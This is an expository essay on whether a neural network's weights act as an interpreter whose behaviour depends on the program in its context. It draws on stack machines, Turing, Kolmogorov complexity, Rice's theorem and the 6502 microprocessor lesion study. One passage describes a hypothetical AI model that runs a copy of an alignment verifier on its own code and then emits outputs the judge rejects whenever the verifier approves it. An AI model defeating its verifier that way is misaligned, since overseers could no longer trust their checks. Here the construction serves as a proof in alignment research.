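# Interpreting the interpreter versus the program it runs in learned systems

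## Interpreters, programs and trained networks

An interpreter is a machine or piece of software that reads a program, which is a list of instructions, and carries it out step by step. A person can understand one without understanding the other. An engineer may know every transistor in the 6502, a processor found in early home computers, and still not know whether the chip is running a game or a spreadsheet, because the wiring is the same in both cases.

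This problem is less clear-cut in neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, which are set by an automatic training procedure. Nobody writes down what the finished network does, so researchers examine its internals, usually expecting to find the answer there. But training might produce something more like a processor than a program, in which case part of the answer would be in the input the network is processing at the time.

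To be exact, the comparison needs two more terms from computing, input and state. The input is the data a program works on. The state is what a running system holds at one moment, such as the numbers in its memory and its place in the program.

### A machine with five instructions

A stack machine is one of the simplest kinds of interpreter. It keeps its working numbers in a stack, a pile that grows and shrinks only at the top. The machine described here has five instructions, and its rule table describes everything it can do.

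| Instruction | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| INPUT | puts the input number on top of the stack |
| PUSH n | puts the number n on top of the stack |
| ADD | takes the top two numbers off and puts back their sum |
| MUL | takes the top two numbers off and puts back their product |
| PRINT | takes the top number off and prints it |

A counter marks the current line of the program. The machine reads that line, applies the matching rule, moves the counter down by one, and stops after the last line. Its state consists of the counter and the stack.

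Suppose the input is 5, and the machine runs two six-line programs. In the stacks below, the top is on the right.

| Step | Program A | Stack afterwards | Program B | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | INPUT | 5 | INPUT | 5 |
| 2 | PUSH 2 | 5, 2 | PUSH 1 | 5, 1 |
| 3 | MUL | 10 | ADD | 6 |
| 4 | PUSH 1 | 10, 1 | PUSH 2 | 6, 2 |
| 5 | ADD | 11 | MUL | 12 |
| 6 | PRINT | empty (prints 11) | PRINT | empty (prints 12) |

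Both runs use the same rule table and input. They also use each rule equally often, so a researcher who measured only how busy each part of the machine was would find no difference. The results differ because program A doubles the number and then adds one, while program B adds one and then doubles. The programs set the order of these steps, so further study of the rule table would not reveal it.

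The rule table still matters, since it determines what the lines mean. If an engineer swapped the rules for ADD and MUL, both programs would print 7. Course notes from the University of Virginia make the same point about real hardware. Memory holds only bytes, and the processor's instruction set, rather than anything in the bytes themselves, determines what the machine should do with them.

Working interpreters are larger but have the same structure. Allison Kaptur's *A Python Interpreter Written in Python* begins with a stack machine that has three instructions and adds 7 and 5. Given a longer list of the same instructions, the unchanged machine adds 7, 5 and 8. The full interpreter, which she wrote with Ned Batchelder, fits into 500 lines and runs most simple Python programs. Reading all 500 lines would not reveal whether the program it is running sorts names or calculates taxes. In *A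 Virtual Machine*, from *Crafting Interpreters*, Robert Nystrom builds another interpreter around a single loop that fetches an instruction, identifies its kind and runs the matching code. He estimates that the interpreter will spend about 90 per cent of its time in that loop when it executes a user's program, so activity in the loop is a poor guide to which program is running.

### Universal machines and stored programs

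The five-instruction machine is an interpreter, but a weak one. It can only add and multiply, so its output is always a polynomial in the input, and it always halts after as many steps as the program has lines. It has no conditional jump, an instruction that moves to another line when some condition holds and so lets a program repeat a step until the work is done. With conditional jumps and enough memory that programs can read and write freely, a fixed machine with a short rule table can carry out any computation, given the right program. Such a machine is called a universal machine.

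Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, showed that a single machine can carry out the computation of any other machine of the kind he defined. Each of these machines has a finite number of internal conditions and a tape divided into squares, and it scans one square at a time. A table lists, for each combination of internal condition and scanned symbol, which symbol to write, which way to move and which condition to enter next. Turing showed how to write any such table as a string of letters. He then designed a machine that, given the string for another machine M at the start of its tape, computes the same sequence of digits as M.

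The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes the universal machine's tape as having two regions. One holds the table of M, the machine being simulated, which serves as the program. The other holds a growing record of M's successive states: what is on M's tape, where M is scanning and which condition it is in. At each step the universal machine finds the line of M's table that fits the latest state and writes out the next state as that line specifies. The universal machine's own table never changes. Turing reached this design by first imagining a machine with M's rules written somewhere inside it. He then observed that if the rules could be taken out and exchanged for others, the result would be very close to a universal machine.

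Engineers soon faced the same choice in hardware. In their 1946 report *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann distinguished two kinds of computer. A special-purpose machine has its instructions built into its physical design. An all-purpose machine needs a memory to hold its instructions and a control unit to execute them. They added that once the instructions are in numerical code, a single memory can hold both instructions and data, provided the machine can tell them apart. Nearly every computer since has followed this stored-program design. It allows a running program to alter instructions, which the three wanted so that the result of one calculation could determine which memory location a later instruction would use.

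In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing compared the digital computer to a human clerk who follows a book of rules and gets a different book for each new job. He argued that, speed aside, nobody needs to design a new machine for each new process, because one computer with a suitable program will do. He calculated that the computer then running at Manchester could be in about 2^165,000 different states, a number with roughly 50,000 digits. That is too many states to list, although a person can draw the machine's design.

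"Interpreter" and "program" are names for roles, and one object can fill both. The Source Academy edition of the textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* gives the example of the expression x * x, which is a program to the user but data to the interpreter, a string of symbols to rearrange by fixed rules. Kaptur's interpreter fills both roles. It interprets the user's Python code, and it is itself a Python program that another interpreter runs, while a processor executes that second interpreter's instructions. Anyone who calls a component "the interpreter" therefore has to say which program it interprets.

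### A transformer language model

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network's weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and normally stay fixed when people use the model. The context is all the text, or other tokens, the model can read when it produces its next output. It includes the user's request, any instructions from the company that runs the model, and the model's output so far.

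A forward pass runs the input once through all the layers of the network. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then updates the vectors in two stages. The first stage, attention, moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies each token's vector x by three weight matrices, Q, K and V, to get a query Qx, a key Kx and a value Vx. For each token y up to and including the current one, the layer computes a matching score (Qx)·(Ky), the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two vectors. It converts the scores into shares that add up to one and mixes the tokens' values into the current token's vector in those proportions. Real models run many such comparisons in parallel in every layer. In the second stage, a small network inside the layer transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector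 into a probability for every possible next token.

Activations are all the numbers the network computes for a particular input: the vectors, queries, keys, values and scores. In the attention stage, for example, the matrices Q and K are the same for every text, but the model computes anew for each text which earlier words influence which later ones.

A single forward pass produces probabilities for the next token. To write a sentence, the surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the network again. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when a new token arrives, so the software stores them and runs the computation only for the new token. This store is the nearest thing a transformer has to working memory, although the model could recompute everything in it from the context and the weights.

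| Part of the model | What happens to it during use |
|---|---|
| Weights | stay fixed |
| Context | grows by one token with each turn of the loop |
| Stored keys and values | grow by one set for each token in the context |
| Other activations | arise in one forward pass and then disappear |

When the same model behaves differently on two occasions, the difference must come from the context or from random token sampling. The weights were identical both times, like the rule table in both runs of the stack machine.

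### Studying weights and studying activations

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a network's internals to work out which computation it performs. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the aim as a complete specification of that computation, possibly one as explicit as pseudocode. Other approaches are less ambitious. Behavioural studies compare inputs with outputs and treat the network as a black box, while attribution studies estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. Mechanistic researchers try to find the causal steps from input to output. Their basic unit of explanation is the feature, which Bereska and Gavves define as a component of the network's representation that does not break down into simpler independent ones. A feature may correspond to a single neuron or to a pattern spread across many.

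Some of this work starts from the weights. In the attention stage, for instance, the matching score for two vectors x and y is xᵀ(QᵀK)y, so the fixed matrix QᵀK contains the layer's whole rule for matching vectors. A researcher can analyse that matrix without running any text through the model, and the findings hold for every text. However, the matrix does not show which vectors will reach the layer, because after the first layer, those vectors depend on how earlier layers processed the context.

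Other work starts from activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Researchers record them over many texts and look for patterns that track something recognisable. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on these recordings to express each one as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of candidate features. The learned dictionary describes the model in general, and researchers can describe a single run by which entries are active and in what order.

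In the stack machine, reading the rule table corresponds to studying weights, and it gives the same result for programs A and B. Recording the stack corresponds to studying activations, and the recordings differ between the two programs. A researcher who has the rule table could recover most of program A from its stack, because a machine that goes from 5 and 2 to 10 must have multiplied. But the first entry, a lone 5, could come from either INPUT or PUSH 5, and only a second run on a different input could distinguish them. Crafting Interpreters resolves this kind of ambiguity more easily, with a tracing mode that prints the stack together with the instruction about to run. Nystrom can add this mode because he knows exactly where his interpreter keeps its program.

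Nobody knows which part of a trained network is the interpreter and which is the program. If a context pairs "sea" with "mer" and "bread" with "pain" and then ends on "house", a capable model will continue with "maison". If the pairs are instead "sea" with "SEA" and "bread" with "BREAD", it will continue with "HOUSE". One natural reading treats the pairs as a short program, "house" as its input and the weights as the rule table. But "maison" appears nowhere in the context, so the weights must supply it, and to that extent the model resembles the special-purpose machine of Burks and his co-authors, whose task is built into its design. A rival reading treats the software that multiplies the matrices as the interpreter and the weights as the program, as in the interpretability researcher Chris Olah's comparison of weights to a program's binary. There could also be several layers of interpretation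 at once, as with Kaptur's Python running on Python.

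## The argument premise by premise

### Two levels of interpretation

Researchers often compare neural networks to software, usually treating the weights as the program. Olah's 2022 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* likens studying a network to reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does from its binary, the file of machine instructions, without seeing the source code. Olah matches the parts as follows.

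| Ordinary software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Program binary | Weights |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Architecture, the fixed plan of layers and operations |
| Program state or memory | Activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature |

Olah also gives a reason to expect reading the weights to work. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the size of the input, so nobody can learn what a network does by going through them all. Programmers avoid the same problem with ordinary software by reading the code, which is far shorter than a list of every input and output. The weights are a finite description too, even if a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Olah expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large program, which engineers have often done, even with whole operating systems.

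Suppose the program in the weights is itself an interpreter, as Kaptur's Python program is. The context then contains a second program, which the interpreter runs.

| Role | Olah's comparison | One level up |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Architecture | Architecture together with the trained weights |
| Program | Weights | Instructions and examples in the context |
| State | Activations | Activations, and the text the model has written so far |

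The second column remains true when the third applies, just as a processor goes on executing instructions while Kaptur's interpreter runs a user's code.

People now commonly describe language models as computers. In his 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Andrej Karpathy compared older networks, such as image classifiers, to fixed-function computers and called prompts the programs of language models. Analytics Drift later quoted him as calling the context window "your lever over the interpreter that is the LLM".

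Writers differ on where to draw the line between program and memory. *Scaffolded LLMs natural language computers* (2023) treats the model as the processor and the whole context, including the prompt, as its working memory. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) treats the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, as the program, and the text that the model reads and extends as memory. Stored-program computers have the same ambiguity because they keep instructions and data in a single memory.

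Olah's reason for reading code also applies to the upper level. A two-page system prompt may govern the answers to every question a customer could ask, and it is much shorter than a list of those answers.

### The premises and the conclusion

The argument can now be stated in four premises.

1. A network's weights can implement a general-purpose interpreter.
2. Training produces such weights.
3. A description of an interpreter leaves open which program it runs.
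4. The program fixes the behaviour that matters.

The conclusion is that reading the weights does not explain that behaviour.

Premise 1 is mathematical. It requires only that suitable weights exist, and researchers have constructed transformers that can run any program. Strictly, premise 2 makes it redundant, because training cannot produce impossible weights. It is still useful against the suspicion that a stack of matrix multiplications could never be an interpreter.

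Premise 2 is empirical, and a proof about what networks can compute does not establish it. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that a publicly available Llama 4 model can simulate a universal machine, but they proved the same for untrained networks with random weights, given a suitable encoding of the symbols. They conclude that training makes a model easier to program without expanding the range of computations it can perform. Premise 2 therefore needs evidence that trained networks take their tasks from the context in ordinary use, as some experiments suggest. It may also hold only in part, since a model that takes its task from the context still gets the word "maison" from its weights.

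Premise 3 is a matter of logic, and mathematics can make it exact. Premise 4 is empirical again, but it also depends on which behaviour someone cares about. A shop that uses a model to answer customers may mainly want to know whether it will apply the refund rules in the system prompt. A safety researcher may want to know whether any prompt could get the model to help with a weapon. Training may have stored much of what determines the researcher's answer in the weights, and if so, premise 4 fails for that question.

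The strong version of the conclusion is that the weights explain nothing about behaviour, and the weak version is that they explain something about it but are not enough to explain it fully.

The strong version is false even for a pure interpreter. The stack machine's rule table determines what the lines of a program mean, and it also supports conclusions about every program. For example, an engineer can prove, without seeing any program, that the machine will never print a fraction if the input and the numbers in the program are whole.

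The weights and the architecture together fully specify a network's behaviour over all possible inputs, as Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*. One could even argue from this that the weights explain everything, but the weak version still holds. The weights specify a function that assigns next-token probabilities to every possible context. They do not specify which context will arrive, just as the stack machine's rule table does not explain why the machine has just printed 11.

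### How much an interpreter reveals about its program

Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of how briefly a particular object can be described, makes premise 3 exact. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) defines the complexity C(x) of a binary string x as the length of the shortest description from which a fixed decoding algorithm can rebuild x. A string of a million zeros has a very short description, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than itself. The conditional complexity C(x|u) is the length of the shortest description of x when the decoder already has another string, u.

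Let u be a complete description of an interpreter U, and let x be a program for it. Knowing the interpreter then saves C(x) − C(x|u) bits in describing the program.

For most programs the saving is tiny, which can be proved by counting. There are 2^n programs that are n bits long, but fewer than 2^(n−k) strings shorter than n − k bits. Once u is fixed, each string can describe at most one program, so fewer than one program in 2^k has a description more than k bits shorter than the program itself. For k = 7, that is less than 1 per cent of programs, and for k = 20, less than one in a million. The count does not depend on the size of the interpreter, so the result holds equally for the 6502 and for a model with a trillion weights.

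*Two heads are better than two tapes* cites a theorem of Kolmogorov and Levin that u helps to describe x about as much as x helps to describe u, up to a small logarithmic term. So if the interpreter's details don't help to describe a program, the program also provides little information about those details.

The count covers most programs but not every one, since an interpreter could contain a copy of a particular program. For individual programs, Shen proves the weaker result that knowing a fixed u shortens the description of any x by at most a constant that depends on u. The constant is roughly the length of u's shortest description, because anyone who lacks u can put that description in front of a description of x that relies on u. This limit is informative for a small interpreter such as Kaptur's, whose 500 lines come to about 20 kilobytes at an average of 40 characters a line. Knowing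 them can shorten the description of a program of several megabytes by only about that much. The limit is useless for a language model, because a hundred billion 16-bit weights take up 1.6 trillion bits, far more than any prompt.

The count has a limit of its own for language models, because it treats all strings of a given length alike and nearly all of them are gibberish. Developers train language models to predict real text, so the weights hold a great deal of information about which contexts are likely. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 131,072 (2^17) takes 17,000 bits to write out plainly. An efficient code based on the model's predictions uses about log₂(1/p) bits for a token to which the model gives probability p. If the model gives each token in turn a probability of one in eight, the whole prompt takes about 3,000 bits.

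A saving that large means a researcher with the weights can learn a lot about what kind of program to expect. But 3,000 bits can still distinguish 2^3,000 prompts, and the weights do not determine which one the model has received. Premise 3 therefore holds for trained models, but in a weaker form than for a processor.

### What no general procedure can decide

Someone who has both the interpreter and the program may still not know what will happen when the program runs. This is partly because the halting problem is unsolvable, which means no procedure can decide for every program and input whether the run will ever stop.

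No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. If one could, an engineer could use it to write a program D that takes the text of another program as its input. D would check whether that program stops when given its own text, then run forever if it does and stop if it doesn't. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction. A universal machine U can run every program, so no procedure can decide, for every program, whether U will stop on it, however well an engineer understands U.

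Rice's theorem extends this result to almost every question about behaviour. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) states it for programs that may run forever on some inputs. If some programs have a property P of what they compute and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has P. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's description, such as whether a machine's description lists more than 100 states, which anyone can check.

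The proof turns a test for P into a test for halting. Suppose that a program which never answers lacks P. (If it has P, the same proof works with "has P" and "lacks P" swapped.) Choose some program g that has P. To find out whether a program M stops on an input i, write a new program that first runs M on i, ignores the result and then does whatever g would do. If M stops, the new program behaves exactly like g, so it has P. If M runs forever, the new program never answers, so it lacks P. A test for P would therefore solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

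*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to AI systems. It assumes a judge, a function that approves or rejects each output, and asks whether a verifier could decide for any given AI model whether the judge would approve all its outputs. To show that no verifier could, the paper describes a model that runs a copy of the verifier on the model's own code. If the verifier decides that the judge would approve all the model's outputs, the model produces one that the judge rejects. If the verifier decides that the judge would not, the model produces only approved outputs.

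These results rule out only a single procedure that works for every program, so people may still be able to prove things about particular programs. For example, we can see without a general procedure that program A on the stack machine doubles its input and adds one.

They also assume unlimited memory. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so a deterministic run of more than 2^m steps must return to an earlier state and then repeat forever. In principle, an engineer could find out whether the run stops by waiting that long. Networks are simpler still, because a forward pass always takes a fixed number of steps. *Unifying Two Types of Scaling Laws* (2025) accordingly treats a finite-precision network as a machine that always halts. Melo and colleagues add that an engineer could test such a network on every possible input. For the 1,000-token prompt above, however, that would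 mean 2^17,000 tests, a number with more than 5,000 digits.

With finite memory, the task is thus no longer impossible, but trying everything would still take hopelessly long. Gumbau Mezquita notes that checking a property of even a single finite system can be PSPACE-hard in the worst case. That makes it at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and computer scientists know of no fast method for all such problems. He also objects to Melo and colleagues that a self-rewriting system might turn into any other finite system, and that no procedure can certify them all. The objection holds only if the system could turn into any of them. If a developer restricts the changes it can make, there are fewer systems to check, and checking them may be manageable.

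Undecidability in the full sense returns only when the text can grow without limit. The proofs by Lewandowski and colleagues depend on this. In their setup, surrounding software appends the model's output to a string that may be longer than the context window, and moves the window along it. A model that works with files and notes outside its context comes closer to this condition than one that answers a single question, although real storage is finite too.

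For the argument about weights, the most important limit of Rice's theorem is that it applies equally to a researcher who has the program, because the procedure it rules out receives the complete program as input. Someone who has read the whole system prompt is under the same restriction as someone who has read only the weights, so undecidability gives no reason to study one instead of the other. The counting argument does give a reason, because it concerns information that someone with only the interpreter lacks.

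### What activations can add

A popular way to put the conclusion is that a model's behaviour lives in its activations and not in its weights. Taken literally, this is a mistake, because the model computes its activations from the weights and the context:

activations = F(weights, context)

next token = G(weights, context, random number)

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes this dependence for models that read from left to right. With the weights fixed, the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The software's choice of each new token can look random, but it is normally deterministic too, as *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) observes, because the software uses a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces random-looking numbers from a starting value. Once the chosen token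 is in the context, it influences later activations in the same way as any other token.

So the activations contain no further information for someone who has the weights and the full context. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a proof of the general rule that no deterministic processing of a string can increase the information it holds about another string by more than a constant.

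Almost no information about the prompt is lost when the model computes its activations, either. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard transformer language models, two different prompts almost surely lead to different vectors at the last token. Exceptions require special weights, such as two tokens with exactly the same starting vector, and ordinary training has zero probability of producing them. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two prompts with the same vector. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the vectors at all positions in one layer. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first vector, keeps that token, and does the same for each later token. So for anyone who has the weights, a complete set of activations contains the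 same information as the context.

Researchers still have good reason to record activations. Classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who would learn nothing from watching a calculation. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define measures of information for observers with limited computing power, and by these measures a deterministic calculation can create information. One example is Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules turn cells on a grid on and off. The rules and the starting grid determine everything that follows, but patterns emerge that move and collide in regular ways. An observer who cannot simulate the whole grid can predict a good deal by learning about those patterns.

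In the stack machine, program A and the input 5 determine that the number 10 will appear on the stack, but a researcher who looks at the stack after the third step can read it off without multiplying. Looking inside a language model could save far more work. A prompt can pair "sea" with "mer" and "bread" with "pain" without naming the task. If the model computes a vector that stands for translation into French, finding that vector may be much easier than deriving the task by tracing billions of multiplications.

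The claim that behaviour lives in the activations is defensible if it means that the activations hold, in usable form, results that would take a great deal of computation to work out from the weights and the context. It is also defensible as a causal claim. When the same weights give different probabilities for two contexts, the difference reaches the output through the activations, because nothing else inside the model has changed.

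### Understanding the parts and understanding the whole

A broader argument for the same conclusion does not depend on the weights being an interpreter. An engineer could know how a transistor switches a current, how to wire transistors into a processor and a memory, how to write machine code, how to build a compiler that translates Python into machine code, and how to program and train a neural network in Python. This engineer would understand every part of the system and every connection between the parts, but would still not understand what the trained network is doing. Interpretability therefore does not compose, in the sense that people may understand a system's parts and how they are joined without anyone understanding the whole system.

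Premise 3 helps explain where the engineer gets stuck. No level of the system determines what runs on top of it. The processor's wiring does not determine the Python code, and the Python code that trains a network does not contain the weights that training will produce. Other engineers wrote what runs at the lower levels and can explain it, but an automatic procedure produced the weights from data, and nobody can explain them in the same way.

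The argument is a warning against plans to divide a network into thousands of small circuits and give each to a different researcher. Every researcher could explain their circuit without anyone understanding the network's behaviour. A similar plan for software security would be to inspect all of a computer's logic gates, the small circuits that combine zeros and ones. Each gate would work correctly even while the computer ran a malicious program.

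Defenders of such plans accept the logic but point out that failure is not inevitable. People regularly build enormous systems from parts they understand and keep the whole system understandable. Chip factories have billions of components, and the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has tens of millions of lines of code. On this view, combining the explanations of many circuits is an engineering project that needs enough people and good coordination. Understanding the lower level can also lead to understanding the higher one. An engineer who knows how a transistor works can then treat it as a switch and ignore the voltages.

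Sceptics reply that people understand such systems only in outline, which is enough to run them but not to guarantee that they are safe. The examples also differ from trained networks in origin, because the designers of a factory or a kernel divide it into modules and choose how the modules connect so that nobody has to think about everything at once. Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems by a stricter version of this method, starting from components that provably have the desired property and combining them only by operations that provably preserve it. In one of their examples, a network's output should be a probability, and a final step that forces every output to lie between 0 and 1 guarantees this, whatever the rest of the network does.

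Training does not guarantee that a network will divide into parts with clean connections. Whether trained networks do so anyway is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement is about the answer. Olah considers modules helpful but variables with separate meanings more important. He argues that a programmer can struggle through a program written as one giant function, but has little hope if its memory does not break down into such variables. For a network, that means finding features that researchers can understand one at a time.

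How much people need to understand also depends on what they want to predict. Suppose a researcher finds that a chess network searches through possible moves and gives high scores to positions in which it is winning. The researcher still cannot say which move the network will make next without running it, but can say with some confidence that it will beat most opponents. Premise 4 is weakest when the behaviour that matters is this general, because an account of the machinery may then predict it for a wide range of inputs.

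## Neuroscience methods applied to a microprocessor

People designed and documented the 6502 microprocessor, so researchers can study it as if it were an unknown natural object and then check their results against the correct explanation. They can't check explanations of a large trained network this way, because nobody has a correct one to compare them with.

The idea began as satire. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), the biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined colleagues studying radios the way they study cells. They sort the components by appearance, remove them one at a time to see which removals silence the radio, and shoot radios with metal particles to match types of damage to types of fault. Lazebnik doubted that they could repair a radio that was merely out of tune, and argued that biology needed a more exact language for describing how parts interact. Brown (2014), in *The tale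 of the neuroscientists and the computer*, told a similar story about a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers with hammer damage and concludes that the video card is necessary for video.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did the experiment for real.

### The chip, the games and the test of success

An earlier project, Visual6502, had photographed the chip's silicon through a microscope and traced the wiring to produce a complete diagram of 3,510 transistors. The team inferred another 1,018, which only hold wires at a default voltage. A simulator based on the diagram gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. No neuroscientist has anything like this for a brain. The chip is also simpler than a brain, since it has a single kind of transistor and always responds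 to the same input in the same way.

Jonas and Kording used three video games in place of an animal's behaviour: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, all for the Atari VCS, a 1977 console with a nearly identical processor. They simulated ten seconds of each game, which covered only the start-up. Nobody played the games, because the simulator ran far too slowly and did not include the joystick hardware.

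They also described in advance what a good explanation would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals that switch internal parts on and off, and executes it, for example by adding the numbers in two registers. The part that adds is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Electrical engineering students learn this explanation, and the study tested whether standard neuroscience methods would lead towards it.

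### Wiring and lesions

Many neuroscientists hope to obtain a connectome, a map of every connection in a nervous system. Jonas and Kording already had the equivalent map for the chip. They took the part of the chip that contains three registers and applied an algorithm that sorts transistors into types by what they connect to and over what distance. One resulting type contained the transistors that store information from one clock tick to the next. Two others mostly turned ones into zeros and zeros into ones, and another controlled traffic between the registers and a shared set of wires.

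These groups of transistors are real, but there is physically only one type of transistor, so the groups reflect a mixture of local and global wiring. No known algorithm can use such groups to work out how the processor fetches, decodes and executes instructions. The wiring diagram was still valuable because it made the simulator possible. Similarly, someone with a network's weights can run the network exactly without being able to explain it.

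A lesion study removes a part to see which abilities disappear. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor to stay on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed to draw a first frame | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one too many, so the published figures contain a small error.)

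By the usual logic of lesion studies, some of the 186 transistors that stopped only one game would be "Donkey Kong transistors." Jonas and Kording call this finding grossly misleading, because the transistors perform simple functions, such as part of an addition, that any game might use.

The five-instruction stack machine shows how the illusion arises. Suppose an engineer removes one rule at a time and runs two programs: program A, which doubles the input and adds one, and a new program consisting of INPUT, PUSH 3, ADD and PRINT. Removing INPUT, PUSH, ADD or PRINT breaks both programs. Removing MUL breaks only program A, so MUL looks like the "program A rule". But program B and every other program that multiplies also need MUL. The lesion shows which programs use a rule but little about what the rule does.

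The other categories are just as hard to interpret. A transistor whose loss stops every game might belong to the clock, the decoder or many other parts. One whose loss has no effect may be essential for an instruction that these games don't use during start-up, or may need to be on at the important moments anyway.

### Recordings of the running chip

Neuroscientists often look for neurons whose firing rate depends on something in the outside world, such as the angle of a line. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a firing and compared every transistor's recent rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors showed strong "tuning" to brightness, but the chip's design shows that none of the five displayed in the paper directly helps set it. The transistors' activity and the picture probably both change as a game moves from one stage to the next,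 which is enough to produce a correlation.

Correlations between transistors were no more helpful. In a sample of 64 during the start of Space Invaders, Jonas and Kording found little or no correlation between most pairs, but the number of transistors that fired together at any moment followed a quite different distribution from the one independent transistors would produce. Real neurons show the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong collective ones, and neuroscientists often hope that it will reveal how neurons interact. The chip produces it with very simple interactions, so the pattern reveals little about the mechanism behind it.

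They then averaged the switching over small areas of the chip to imitate local field potentials, the summed electrical signals an electrode picks up from many nearby neurons. The averages looked much like brain recordings. Different areas had different rhythms, and signal strength fell with frequency in roughly the way that some researchers take as evidence that a brain organises itself into a critical state between order and disorder. Nobody thinks the 6502 organises itself this way, and its rhythms are by-products of the computation that are weak evidence of where information flows.

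Granger causality is a statistical method for finding such flows. Signal X "Granger-causes" signal Y if the past values of X and Y together predict Y better than the past values of Y alone. Applied to the averages from five areas, the method correctly showed the decoder influencing the status bits (which record facts such as whether the last result was zero) and the registers influencing the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of arithmetic. But for Donkey Kong it also showed communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Only someone who already knew the design could tell which results were correct. Each of the five areas also matched a known functional unit, an advantage the method would rarely have in a brain.

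The most successful analysis applied non-negative matrix factorisation to all 3,510 transistors at once. This method approximates a table of activity, here transistors by time steps, as the sum of a few patterns whose strengths vary over time. Jonas and Kording set the number of patterns to six by hand, because that gave the most interpretable results, and compared the patterns with 25 signals they knew the chip used. Two of the patterns followed the two phases of the clock, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it.

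These discoveries about the machine are correct but minor. Almost any computer has a clock and switches between reading and writing, and neither fact explains what the chip does with an instruction once it has read it. The discoveries also depended heavily on the list of 25 signals, without which a researcher would have had only six unlabeled curves.

### Explaining the chip and explaining the game

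Standard analyses, applied in a fairly routine way to complete data, did not produce the textbook account of the chip. In computing terms, they failed to explain the interpreter. Jonas and Kording conclude that more data would not have helped and that neuroscience needs better theories and methods. They do not conclude that the chip is impossible to understand, since engineers already understand it.

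Knowledge of the hardware cannot explain Donkey Kong. People sometimes draw this conclusion from the study, but it follows from where the game's rules are stored, not from the experiment's results. Even if a new method had produced a complete and correct account of how the processor fetches, decodes and executes instructions, that account would not explain why the ape throws barrels, because the rules are in the cartridge. The same transistors run Pitfall when a different cartridge is inserted. *Programming like it's 1977* (Tornhill, 2024) explains that a game's logic, graphics and sound all have to fit into 4 kilobytes of read-only memory, and that the console has 128 bytes of working memory and no operating system.

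The third premise of the argument about weights is that a description of an interpreter leaves open which program it runs. This would still be true if every neuroscience method had succeeded. Jonas and Kording come close to this premise when they say that no transistor specialises in a game, and when they suggest that lesions would mean more if the experimenter controlled the exact code running at the time. But they wanted to control the code to isolate functions of the chip, not to explain the code itself. Jonas does say in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, a page about the project, that people designed the system "from the transistor all the way up to the software", but none of the analyses examined the cartridge.

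The limit applies to knowledge of the wiring, not to the recordings. Each time the 6502 fetches an instruction, it puts an address on one set of wires and receives a byte on another. An engineer who understood the chip could log both in the simulator and list every instruction that ran, in order. Jonas and Kording therefore had access to much of Donkey Kong's start-up code but did not try to recover it. Code that did not run during start-up, such as the rules for losing a life, would be missing from the log. Explaining the interpreter thus helps even someone who cares only about the game, because it shows where in the recordings to find the program and how to read it.

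### Lesions to program memory

The experimenters could have damaged the cartridge instead of the chip. A 4-kilobyte cartridge holds 32,768 bits, more than nine times the number of transistors in the wiring diagram, and a simulator could flip each bit in turn. The machine's design makes the effects roughly predictable.

| What the flipped bit belongs to | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The picture of a moving figure | One dot of the figure is wrong wherever it appears |
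| A colour value | Something on the screen has the wrong colour |
| The starting number of lives | The player gets more or fewer lives |
| An "add" instruction (01101001 becomes 11101001) | The game subtracts at that point |
| A "jump if equal" instruction (11110000 becomes 11010000) | The game jumps in exactly the opposite cases |

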